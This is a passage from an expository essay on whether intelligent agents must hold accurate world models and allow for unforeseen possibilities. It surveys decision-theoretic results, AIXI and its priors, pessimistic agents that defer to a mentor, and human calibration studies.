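average error ≤ *t*(γ)/√*n* + δ̄/*c*(γ) + a term that shrinks like 1/*n*

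Here δ̄ is the agent's average regret over all the bets, and *t*(γ) = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). For γ = 0.25, *t*(γ) is √3, or about 1.73. With an average regret of 0.05, and leaving out the last term, the bound is

- *n* = 100: 0.173 + 0.075 ≈ 0.25
- *n* = 10,000: 0.017 + 0.075 ≈ 0.09

Whether an average error of 0.09 is small depends on the number of states. The chances of all possible next states add up to 1, so in a world with 11 states the average chance is 1/11, or 0.091. Someone who guessed zero for every state would have an average error of 0.091, which is within the bound. In a world with 11 or more states, the guarantee is no better than this useless guess. More attempts don't help much, because *c*(γ) is always below 1 and the bound can never fall below the average regret of 0.05. The theorem gives a substantial guarantee for large worlds only if the agent's regret is extremely low.

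The theorem guarantees only this much, but a real agent's model could be much better, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. The weak bound also reflects the fact that a low average can hide large errors. An agent with an average regret of 0.05 could be completely wrong about roughly one transition in 20 and perfect on all the others. If the transitions it gets wrong are the dangerous ones, it will misjudge the most important risks even though its average regret is low.

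### Bets at different odds

In both theorems so far, the agent can see the state of the world. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result of Richens and colleagues to agents that can't, but notes that such agents may not always need the true probabilities. For example, if every state looks the same to the agent, the best way to act may not depend on those probabilities.

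To study hidden states, Nayebi lets the agent bet on what it will observe after a fixed series of actions. Low regret on these bets requires the agent to pick the likelier side when the chances are far from equal, but not to know how likely that side is. Nayebi constructs pairs of worlds in which a hidden fact holds with different probabilities, say 60% in one and 90% in the other, and every even-odds bet has the same best answer in both. Misclassification error has the same weakness, since it doesn't distinguish 80% from 99%.

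The remedy is to vary the odds. The agent chooses between a prize if an event happens and a lottery that gives the same prize with a known chance, instead of betting for or against the event. The MIT notes use the same method, but Nayebi compares the agent's answers with the true probability. If there are ten lotteries with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, an agent facing an event with an 80% chance should prefer the event to the first eight. The estimate is the share of lotteries it turns down, which here is eight out of ten, or 80%. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the average squared error of the estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this is 0.0225, or a typical error of 0.15. With a single even-odds lottery, the typical error can be as large as 0.5 even if the agent never makes a mistake.

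Real decisions often resemble bets of this kind. Choosing between Plan A and Plan B means judging whether the failure rate is above or below 4.35%, and a different prize would change that threshold. An agent that must do well across many decisions with different stakes therefore needs fairly accurate probabilities, not just a sense of what is likely.

Bets on repeated events can also test whether an agent notices that a probability is poorly grounded. Both of the earlier agents give Plan B a 2% chance of failing, but one relies on a long record, while the other sees a 10% chance that the plan fails one time in five. The agent with the long record gives two failures in a row a chance of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, and the other gives them 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4%. After one failure, the first agent still puts the chance that the next run fails at 2%, while the second puts it at 20% and should switch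 to Plan A. If the tasks include such situations often enough, and at suitable odds, an agent can't do well while treating the two 2% estimates alike.

To tell such situations apart, an agent must remember what has happened. Nayebi proves a lower bound on the regret of an agent that doesn't. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has an 80% chance after one and a 20% chance after the other. An agent with the same memory of both must bet the same way after both, so its regret averages at least 0.375 over the two. The same argument applies to an agent whose surroundings switch between regimes, if the switch reverses which bet is best. Under Nayebi's theorem, a program that couldn't detect such a switch, like the one that sold futures during the 2010 crash, could not have low regret on tests that included enough such crashes.

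### Distinctions that the tasks don't test

Nayebi states that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals don't test. With ten lotteries, for instance, the lowest chance on offer is 5%. An agent that treats a 1% chance of disaster as impossible still gives the right answer every time, because it correctly prefers the 5% lottery. To force it to tell 1% from 0.01%, its designers would need to include lotteries between those two values and give them enough weight that mistakes would noticeably raise its average regret.

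The tasks may also fail to show which dangers occur together. Suppose two valves each work half the time, and an agent can open only one on each occasion. The valves might always work or fail together, or exactly one might work each time. The agent sees the same frequencies in both cases, so even a perfect record doesn't reveal whether the other valve would have worked. Nayebi proves in general that knowing the chances for each action separately doesn't settle such questions. If a factory later relies on both valves at once, it has a working backup only in the second case.

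An agent whose probabilities are accurate wins the bets even if it doesn't know how reliable its judgement is. That knowledge would help a less accurate agent improve, but training could correct the same errors without giving the agent the ability to assess itself. The theorems also assume a fixed set of possible states or observations, so they don't cover possibilities that nobody listed.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model. They don't prove that the agent uses this information to plan, and they decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. Suppose somebody wrote an enormous table that gave the right move for every goal in every situation. An observer could extract accurate probabilities from the table, just as from a competent robot. Whoever wrote the table must have learned those probabilities somehow, but the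 table itself would only match situations to moves. It would be as safe as an agent that understood the risks when pursuing the goals it covered, but it would have no entry for anything else.

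## Formal results on possibilities an agent has never considered

Every theorem in the previous section starts from a fixed list of states or observations. Leonard Savage's own theorem does too, but he did not think anyone could write down the full list. In *The Foundations of Statistics* he contrasted two proverbs. "Look before you leap" means listing every act and outcome in advance and choosing once, while "cross that bridge when you come to it" means leaving some choices for later. Taken to the extreme, the first proverb requires you to plan the rest of your life today, in full detail, for every way the world might turn out. Savage thought this was ridiculous, and that nobody could plan even a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

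If no agent can list every possibility, allowing for the unlisted ones might be impossible, or it might be a skill that only some agents have. If it is a skill, a superintelligence would need to have it.

### Small worlds

Savage applied his theory to "small worlds", simplified descriptions that leave out most of what could happen. His cook, deciding whether to add a sixth egg to an omelette, is in a small world with two states, in which the egg is either good or rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first means washing the saucer, but it saves the omelette if the egg smells bad. A larger world might include a third state, in which the egg smells fine but will make the guests ill. The saucer doesn't reveal this, and throwing the egg away, which looked wasteful, may be the best choice. The cook can meet all of Savage's conditions in the small world and still choose badly in the larger one.

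Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. His theorem therefore applies only after the agent has decided what to leave out, and unknown unknowns arise from that decision.

### A theorem about unawareness

Economists usually represent knowledge with a state space, a list of all the ways the world might be. An agent knows a fact if it is true in every state the agent can't rule out. This works well for a card player who knows about jokers but not whether this deck has one. It works badly for a player who has never heard of jokers, because she doesn't know that she doesn't know whether the deck has one.

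Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, showed that the problem is general. Applied to the card player, their argument uses four conditions:

- If she is unaware of something, she doesn't know it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of jokers in particular, since to know this she would have to have the idea of a joker.
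- If she is unaware of jokers, she is also unaware of being unaware of them.
- She knows everything that is true in every state.

Suppose she is unaware of jokers. Then she is also unaware of her unawareness, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know she is unaware of jokers. But in every state, she doesn't know she is unaware of jokers. She knows whatever is true in every state, so she does know that she doesn't know this. This is a contradiction, so an agent that meets all four conditions is unaware of nothing.

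The condition most open to doubt seems to be that the agent knows everything that is true in every state. "Either this deck holds a joker or it doesn't" is true in every state, but she can't know it without the idea of a joker. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that unawareness violates this condition, so nobody can use the condition to refute the standard model, and proposes a revised version that leaves room for unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) also denies that the 1998 result establishes its claim. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may fail for one, but that there is no reason to think they fail for the other two. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, instead generalise the model so that several people can each be unaware of different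 things and the usual conditions on unawareness still hold.

The theorem limits a way of modelling agents, but doesn't show that agents can't cope with unawareness. The card player can't think "I am unaware of jokers", but she can think "there are probably cards I have never heard of", which is enough reason to keep some money in reserve.

### Revising beliefs when the list grows

A card player who has never considered jokers will have to revise her probabilities when someone draws one. Bayes' rule doesn't tell her how, because it only moves probability between possibilities she has already considered. Karni and Vierø (2013) propose a rule for this situation in *Reverse Bayesianism*. When an agent discovers a new possibility, it gives that possibility some probability and scales down the old ones in proportion. This reverses what a Bayesian does after learning that some outcomes are impossible,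 which is to remove them and scale up the others in proportion.

For example, suppose an agent thinks that Plan B works with probability 98%, fails through overheating with probability 1.5% and fails through a power cut with probability 0.5%. It then discovers that a software fault could also stop the plan, and gives this a probability of 3%. It multiplies each of the old figures by 0.97:

| Outcome | Before | After |
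|---|---|---|
| Plan B works | 98% | 95.06% |
| Overheating | 1.5% | 1.455% |
| Power cut | 0.5% | 0.485% |
| Software fault | not listed | 3% |

Overheating is still three times as likely as a power cut. The total chance of failure is now 4.94%, so Plan B is worth 15 − 115 × 0.0494 = 9.32. The agent should therefore switch to Plan A, which gains 10 for certain.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on choices, as Savage did. One condition is that the agent's ranking of lotteries with known chances doesn't depend on which acts it is aware of. In an earlier working paper, they distinguish three kinds of discovery: a new act, a new consequence, and a new link between an act and a consequence that the agent already knew about. The software fault is a new link, because the agent knew that Plan B could fail but not that software could make it fail.

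The rule is less convincing when a discovery is also evidence about the old possibilities. If the agent learns that most factories use a coolant it had never heard of, overheating should become less likely compared with a power cut. The rule also doesn't determine the 3%. The agent has to get that number from somewhere else, and only after the discovery, when it may be too late to switch plans.

In a later model, Karni and Vierø (2014) let the agent anticipate discoveries. The agent has a probability of finding something it can't now imagine, and a utility for that consequence, which may not exist. This is close to the third of the four abilities, allowing for outcomes that are not on the list. But both numbers come from the agent's choices and neither has to be accurate, so an agent can be consistent even if it puts the chance of such a discovery at one in a trillion.

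### Estimating the chance of something new

An agent can sometimes use its own record to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. I. J. Good published a rule for doing so in 1953, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, and credited Alan Turing with the idea. Under the Good–Turing rule, the estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. If 6 kinds of event occurred exactly once in 200 trials, the estimate is 6/200, or 3%.

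The events an agent has seen can help it estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. Suppose someone picks one of the 200 events at random. The chance that none of the other 199 is of the same kind is exactly 6 in 200, because only six events are of a kind that occurred once. If the next event comes from the same source, its chance of being of a new kind should be about the same.

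This supplies the number missing from the Plan B example. Suppose that the 200 trials were earlier runs of similar plans, and that the agent counts every new kind of event as a failure. It adds 3 percentage points to the 2% on its list and gets a failure rate of 5%, at which Plan A is better. (Scaling down the old figures first gives 4.94% and the same decision.)

The estimate is rough. With 4 one-off events in the record, the agent would add 2 percentage points to the failure rate and choose Plan B, which would be worth 10.4. With 5, it would add 2.5 points and choose Plan A. Counting every new kind of event as a failure is also cautious. If only half are failures, the failure rate is 3.5% and Plan B is worth 10.98.

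The rule also rests on assumptions that can fail when the stakes are highest:

- The next event must come from the same source as the past ones. A burglar who studies the record in order to do something new breaks this assumption.
- The agent must sort events into kinds sensibly. If it sorts so finely that no two events match, all 200 are one-offs and the rule gives 100%.
- The record must include the worst events. If some kind of event would have destroyed the agent, no surviving agent has it in its record.
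- There must be a record. The rule has nothing to work with when a plan is the first of its kind.

Even when these assumptions hold, the rule estimates the chance of a surprise, not the size of the loss. If one surprise in a hundred causes a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, a 3% chance of a surprise means an average loss of about 6 instead of 3. The Good–Turing rule therefore shows that an agent can allow for unlisted possibilities in some situations, and so can a statistician with a notebook. An agent that had the record the rule needs and still gave surprises no chance would be making a mistake that people could correct.

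### An agent with every computable possibility on its list

AIXI, the top scorer on Legg and Hutter's measure, seems to avoid the problem altogether. It assigns a nonzero probability to every computable environment, including worlds with jokers, software faults and burglars. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where he claims to give strong arguments that it is the most intelligent model possible that doesn't depend on a particular environment.

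AIXI also keeps some probability for changes that have never happened. Suppose 200 observations fit a simple rule. One program always follows that rule, and another follows it for 200 steps and then does something else. If the second program is 15 bits longer, AIXI gives it 1/2^15, or about a thirty-thousandth, of the first program's weight. The observations can't change this ratio, because both programs predicted them equally well. Many other programs describe other changes, and their weights add to the probability AIXI gives to a surprise.

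Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter (2026), describe AIXI in *From AGI to ASI* as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. They explain that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It tries an unfamiliar action when what it expects to learn is worth more than the reward it gives up, and stops exploring once it is certain enough. Nobody can build AIXI, and algorithms that approximate it by brute force need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence. A real machine must therefore leave out most possibilities and, unlike AIXI, needs some way to allow for them.

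### Priors that keep AIXI ignorant

Including a possibility in an agent's prior doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever find out about it. AIXI's prior depends on the lengths of programs, which depend on the universal Turing machine that runs them, much as they would depend on the choice of programming language. For pure prediction, this choice matters little in the long run, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by no more than a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that no such bound holds for AIXI, because it has to act as well as predict.

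One of Leike and Hutter's examples is the "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable way of behaving, such as always pulling the left of two levers. It includes a world that looks normal as long as the agent pulls the left lever, but gives it zero reward forever if it pulls the right one, which they call going to hell. The prior gives this world a very high weight but still leaves every other computable world some chance.

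With one choice of numbers, the agent assigns a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91%, to being in the hell world. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so it expects at most 0.09 from the right lever, even if that lever gives the maximum reward in the normal world. If the left lever is worth 0.3, the agent will keep pulling it. The two worlds look the same until it pulls the right lever, so nothing it sees before then will change the probability. It will try the right lever only if it expects almost no reward from the left one.

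This agent might pass every test of calibration. Whatever its prior, AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, so its forecasts for the left lever will become accurate. It never pulls the right lever, so it never checks its forecasts for that one. Nayebi found that a theorem can't show an agent must draw distinctions its tasks don't test, and here the agent's own choices leave the right lever untested.

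A bad prior can severely harm AIXI's performance. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but whose prior makes it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, whereas random guessing would get half right. They also construct an "indifference prior", under which an AIXI with a finite lifetime considers every action equally good and so might do anything. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from acting at all.

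The choice of machine also affects the intelligence score. Leike and Hutter imagine a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to a world where the first action decides whether the agent gets full reward forever or none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. By building such a world around a chosen behaviour, they can make almost any computable agent score close to 1, including one that does nothing. They can also make AIXI score close to zero. AIXI has the highest score only if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI's prior, so Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

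Leike and Hutter accept the objection that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that programs for an ordinary machine need only a few extra bits to run on the new one, and vice versa. The dogmatic machine in the lever example can meet this requirement. It needs about four extra bits to run ordinary programs, and the translation in the other direction is also short if the behaviour it enforces is simple. The proposal also requires us to choose an ordinary machine, which raises the same problem.

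The milder version of the problem is more worrying, because a superintelligence's designers are unlikely to give it a dogmatic prior on purpose. According to Leike and Hutter, the problem arises because an agent that values early rewards more than later ones has to start using what it knows before it has explored enough, so it keeps its initial bias. They add that the result applies to Bayesian learners in general. An agent could therefore reason perfectly about an enormous list of possibilities and never discover that a much better or much more dangerous one is true.

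Extra exploration helps an agent correct its prior, which it may never do if it avoids every untested action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But in a world with real traps, exploration may lead the agent into one, and an agent that tests everything may not survive. Leike and Hutter note that an agent called BayesExp, which explores enough to perform optimally on average in the long run, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

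### Pessimism about untried actions

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a cautious agent with a mentor who makes up for its lack of exploration. The agent selects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models.

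Suppose the agent has three models, with probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%, and β is 95%. It considers the first two. A new action is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0 in the second, and a familiar action is worth 0.5 in both. The agent chooses the familiar action because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0 for the new action. If β were 85%, the agent would consider only the first model and would choose the new action.

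At each step, the agent may also defer to a mentor, who then acts for it. It is more likely to defer when the mentor might get much more reward than the agent's own worst-case estimate, and it always defers when every option has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of it deferring falls to zero. If a mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time instead of copying the mentor.

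Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given unprecedented event, even if its designers couldn't have described the event in advance. The proof uses a model that is identical to the true world until the event happens, after which reward is zero forever. No evidence can rule this model out before the event. As long as the agent considers this model, the worst case for causing the event is zero reward, so the agent will do something else or ask the mentor.

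This imaginary world is almost the same as the hell world in the dogmatic prior. In both cases, the agent avoids an action because of a danger it can't test without taking the action. This caution saves Cohen and Hutter's agent from a catastrophe but makes Leike and Hutter's agent miss a better lever. Whether the caution is wise depends on what the untried action would do, which the agent doesn't know. Cohen and Hutter's agent at least has a mentor who can try the other lever.

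The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. The agent avoids the event with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the probability that the agent first gives to the true world, and *c* is the weight of the imaginary copy as a fraction of *w*. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 1 in 1,000, keeping the chance of causing the event below 5% requires a β of 99.99995%. If the agent first watches the mentor for long enough to raise *w* to 50%, a β of 99.9975% is enough. Extreme pessimism also has a price. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which always assuming the worst did more harm than good.

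"Unknown unknowns" in Cohen and Hutter's title mostly means dangers that the designers haven't thought of. The proof assumes that the agent's models include the true world and a copy of it in which the event is disastrous. The agent may not understand what would be bad about the event, but it must have a model that can detect the event. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption because their agent, like AIXI, may have an unlimited number of models. They acknowledge that the agent is intractable unless its set of models is very simple. The result also covers only events that the agent causes, which excludes earthquakes, for example.

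### What AIXI leaves out

AIXI considers only computable environments and isn't itself computable, so it can't consider a world that contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist" because it treats itself as standing outside the world. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

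Suppose a technician plans to edit AIXI's code tonight. AIXI can predict that the technician will come and that the building will look different tomorrow. But it plans as if tomorrow's actions will be its own best choices, because none of its hypotheses allow something in the world to change how it chooses. This is a serious blind spot that a person with no mathematical training could point out, even though AIXI has the highest possible intelligence score. It concerns AIXI's own reliability as well as its list of outcomes.

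Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct remedy, letting the agent predict its own actions by the same method it uses for everything else, with mixed results. They consider an environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it as its reward, a pattern a human would notice at once. If an adversary chooses the actions, the agent can fail to learn this pattern. Rescaling the agent's predictions to add up to 1 lets it learn any environment without randomness. They also point out that a real agent would choose its own actions and might never produce the sequence that causes the failure.

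They are more hopeful about "reflective" AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. This version can include agents like itself among its hypotheses, but it still needs unlimited computing power. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory also lets an agent reason about a world that contains it and other universal agents. AIXI's dualism is therefore a defect in its definition that designers can fix in theory, and other ideal agents need not share it.

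Some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses predict a number of observations and then produce nothing more, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. One tradition treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is just as natural to treat it as total ignorance about what comes next.

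The two readings can lead to different decisions. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance to an outcome worth 10 and a 30% chance to an outcome worth 2, and the other 10% is missing. The table shows what the gamble is worth under three treatments of the missing 10%.

| Treatment of the missing 10% | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|
| Death, which this agent values at 0 | 6 + 0.6 + 0 = 6.6 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worse of the two outcomes | 6 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 6.8 |
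| Ignore it and scale up the rest | 6.6/0.9 = 7.33 |

The most common proposal for getting rid of the missing probability is to ignore it, which also gives the highest value. An agent that did this would behave as if its surviving hypotheses covered everything. For AIXI's usual goal of collecting reward, treating the missing probability as death or as ignorance gives the same value, because the worst case is that no more reward arrives. The two interpretations can give different values for other goals, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches the real chance of death. It also doesn't measure the unforeseen, because it depends on which programs happen to stop. But Wyeth and Hutter's work shows that an ideal agent can represent "none of my hypotheses covers this" without inventing a description of what might happen.

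### Uncertainty about one's own reasoning

AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it is never uncertain about the result of a calculation, but a real agent can be. For example, a real agent can sensibly assign a 10% probability to each possible value of a digit of π that nobody has computed. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the definition of π determines the digit, so each value must have a probability of 0 or 1.

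*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm adjusts its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if it kept pricing tickets that a digit is 7 at 20 cents when only a tenth of the digits were 7s, a trader could keep making money by selling those tickets. In the long run, the algorithm's probabilities become well calibrated on such questions, and also on questions about what its own probabilities are.

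An ideal reasoner can therefore know something about its own reliability without circularity or infinite regress, but the algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only eventually. It also works within a fixed formal language, so it can represent uncertainty about whether a statement is true, but it never detects that the language lacks a word for something.

Genewein and colleagues include ignorance in their table of fundamental limits on superintelligence, along with the speed of light and the limits of logic. Their standard for superintelligence is to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, which doesn't require complete knowledge. This seems right, because if missing a possibility disqualified an agent, no agent that anyone could build would be superintelligent, and neither would AIXI. But a group of experts will usually include someone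 who keeps a record of past surprises, holds some resources in reserve and asks what the others have left out. An agent that did none of these things could be excused for failing to foresee a particular surprise, but not for being certain that it had considered every possibility.

### Luck and evolution

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a forum essay online by 2011, calls intelligence a searchlight for unknown unknowns. The essay accepts that an intelligent agent, unlike evolution, can think ahead, experiment directly, copy other agents' solutions, and cross gaps where every intermediate step would make things worse. But it argues that both intelligence and evolution rely on "dumb luck" to find anything truly new. It suggests that people made many discoveries while looking for something else, and that the noisiness of the human brain may help by distracting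 us.

Intelligence still matters when discoveries depend on luck. Suppose each experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing something nobody expected. A researcher who runs 100 experiments has about a 10% chance of at least one discovery. One who runs 1,000 has a 63% chance, and one who runs 10,000 is almost certain to find something. An agent that works faster, chooses experiments in less familiar areas and recognises odd results is more likely to make such a discovery. The essay's best reply is that discoveries may become rarer as intelligence increases. If the next discovery is ten times rarer, an agent that runs 1,000 experiments has only a 10% chance of finding it. Nobody knows whether discoveries become rarer faster than the ability to search improves.

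The essay also asks why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone. A later commenter points out that one now has. This is good evidence against doubts about machine learning, but it is little evidence about unknown unknowns, because chess is a closed game. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues cite AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices and constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow. These results are new, but they answer questions that people had already asked.

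Lehman and colleagues make a more careful case for evolution. They contrast two strategies for an open world. In "anticipate-and-train", people collect problems, add others they expect to arise, and train one system to solve them all. They say much of machine learning follows this strategy. In "diversify-and-filter", a process keeps producing different ways of surviving, and later events eliminate those that don't work. Each species is in effect a bet about the future. Coelacanths, which are fish, have lasted for about 400 million years, although nothing in their evolution predicted what would happen.

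Lehman and colleagues also argue that optimising for known risks can make an agent more vulnerable to unknown ones. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent will work in the same world it trained in, and the harder its designers optimise it, the more it relies on this assumption. This is a good criticism of training methods, but it doesn't show that evolution has something that intelligence can't use. They acknowledge that nothing prevents machine learning from adopting diversify-and-filter, and their examples of it include science and market competition, which are both run by intelligent people.

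Evolution is also a poor model for a single agent, because its robustness depends on having many lineages, most of which die out. If 1,000 independent lineages each have a 1% chance of surviving some unforeseen change, about ten should survive, and at least one almost certainly will, but any given lineage has a 99% chance of extinction. A superintelligence could imitate the 1,000 lineages by running many small trials, keeping different kinds of backup and limiting how much any one failure can destroy. But it would have to know that it needed these protections and set them up before it put everything into one plan.

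## Studies of human intelligence and judgement under risk

If high intelligence usually brings an understanding of risk, people who do well on intelligence tests should also be better at judging probabilities and at knowing how far to trust their own judgement. Psychologists and economists have tested this on tens of thousands of people. More intelligent people do better on many measures, but their advantage ranges from large to barely detectable, and on some measures they have none.

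### Whether people who know more know how much they know

Psychologists often measure calibration by asking general-knowledge questions and having people say how likely each of their answers is to be right. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report typical results. People are right about 60% of the time when they are 70% confident, about 75% of the time when they are 90% confident, and about 80% of the time when they say they are certain. Someone who is certain of an answer will accept a bet that pays $1 if they are right and costs $10 if they are wrong. With a 20% error rate, they lose an average of $1.20 per bet.

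Some psychologists think these experiments exaggerate the problem. According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, an article on probability judgements, they argue that researchers choose too many trick questions, in which a usually reliable clue points to the wrong answer. For example, a country's most famous city is often its capital, but quiz writers are more likely to ask about Australia, where the most famous city, Sydney, is not the capital. When researchers pick questions at random from a natural set, overconfidence often shrinks or disappears.

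People are most overconfident on hard questions and are underconfident on very easy ones. This makes it difficult to compare people, because the same quiz is harder for some than for others. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff investigated whether people who know more also know more about how much they know. They found that people who did badly were especially overconfident, but concluded that people in general are not very sensitive to how much they really know. Suppose two people are 75% confident in every answer, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%. The first is overconfident by 15 points and the second is underconfident by only 5, so the second seems to have more self-knowledge, even though neither can tell which of their answers are wrong.

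Studies of students have a similar problem. *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* compares 110 students' predicted and actual exam grades. Students in the top quarter of the class predicted their grades more accurately than those in the bottom half, and the quarter a student was in accounted for 30% of the variation in prediction error. However, the error is the predicted grade minus the actual grade, so a low grade automatically makes a student look more overconfident. If everyone predicted 80, the prediction would be 20 points too high for a student who scored 60 and 5 points too low for one who scored 85.

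Some of the difference may still be real. Kruger and Dunning argued in 1999 that people often need the same skill to recognise a right answer as to produce one. For example, someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and also fail to notice the mistakes. If this is right, an agent that mastered a subject would also learn a lot about its own reliability in that subject. But it might not be any better at recognising when a question fell outside the subject.

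### Forecasts about money and survival

*Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* (Dawson, 2023) used a large British survey to study people's forecasts of their own finances, which matter more to most people than quiz questions. Each year, participants said whether they expected to be better off financially in a year's time, worse off or about the same. Dawson compared their answers with the later change in their household income, counting a rise of more than 5% as better off and a fall of more than 5% as worse off. The data cover 36,312 people, with about seven forecasts each. Participants had also taken five short tests of memory, verbal fluency and reasoning, and Dawson combined the results into a single age-adjusted score.

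Dawson calls a forecast extremely optimistic when someone expects to be better off financially and ends up worse off. After adjusting for income, education and other circumstances, he estimates that 9.5% of forecasts by people with very low cognitive test scores (two standard deviations below average) are extremely optimistic, compared with 6.2% of forecasts by people with very high scores (two above). People with very high scores were also 22% more likely to be right than people with very low scores.

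These differences are small. Before any adjustment, the correlation between test scores and forecasting correctly was only 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation is low partly because luck has a large effect on anyone's income in a given year. Dawson's figures also imply that people did only slightly better than chance. Their forecasts were right 31.2% of the time, but if the forecasts had been randomly shuffled among them, about 28.7% would still have been right.

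Dawson's measure is also crude. People expected to be "about the same" in 63% of forecasts, but their income stayed within 5% in only 23% of cases, so many of them probably meant something looser than "within 5%". Dawson got similar results with thresholds from 2.5% to 12.5%.

It is also unclear how much of the difference is better judgement, because people with very high scores were 53% more likely to make the opposite mistake, expecting to be worse off and ending up better off. Intelligence seems to go with more pessimistic forecasts as well as more accurate ones. A pessimistic forecaster will often be right when things go badly, without any insight into which years will be bad.

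Dawson used a better measure in a later paper, *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), which studied 3,946 people over 50 in England who had estimated their probability of living to certain ages. The University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025) explains that he compared these estimates with official life tables, taking into account differences in health, lifestyle and genes linked to long life. The errors of people in the lowest 2.5% for IQ were more than twice as large as those of people in the top 2.5%. More intelligent people were more consistent and made smaller errors both when they overestimated their chances and when they underestimated them, so pessimism alone can't explain their greater accuracy.

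Dawson also looked at genetic variants linked to IQ. Chance largely determines which variants a child inherits, so they are less likely than IQ itself to reflect a privileged upbringing. People with more of these variants made better forecasts, which is some evidence that intelligence itself improves forecasting. But the variants might also improve forecasts in other ways, for example by keeping people in education longer.

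Dawson's results are good evidence that intelligence helps people attach sound probabilities to known outcomes, the first of the four abilities. They are weaker evidence on whether intelligent people know how reliable their own judgement is. Someone who has read that most 65-year-olds live past 80 can give a good estimate without knowing how reliable their judgement is.

### Experts who are confident when they are wrong

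A superintelligence would presumably know far more than any human expert. Experts tend to be better calibrated than other people, but they still make large mistakes. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* examines forecasts of the size of the COVID-19 pandemic. For each of four questions, people gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain the true figures for three of the four questions on average. The study looked separately at non-experts with high numeracy (skill with numbers and probabilities).

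| Group | People | Average number of ranges containing the true figure | People with exactly three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 93 | 1.82 | 22% |
| Highly numerate non-experts | 434 | 0.68 | 4% |
| All non-experts | 1,459 | 0.49 | 2% |

The last column makes people look worse than they are. If the four questions were independent, even a perfectly calibrated person would have only a 42% chance of getting exactly three right. They weren't independent either, because a pandemic that is worse than expected can put several figures outside a person's ranges at once. But these problems don't explain why the average non-expert got fewer than one range in four right, which happened because their ranges were much too narrow. High numeracy helped only a little and expertise helped much more, so a person can be very good at working with probabilities and still overestimate how much they know about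 epidemics.

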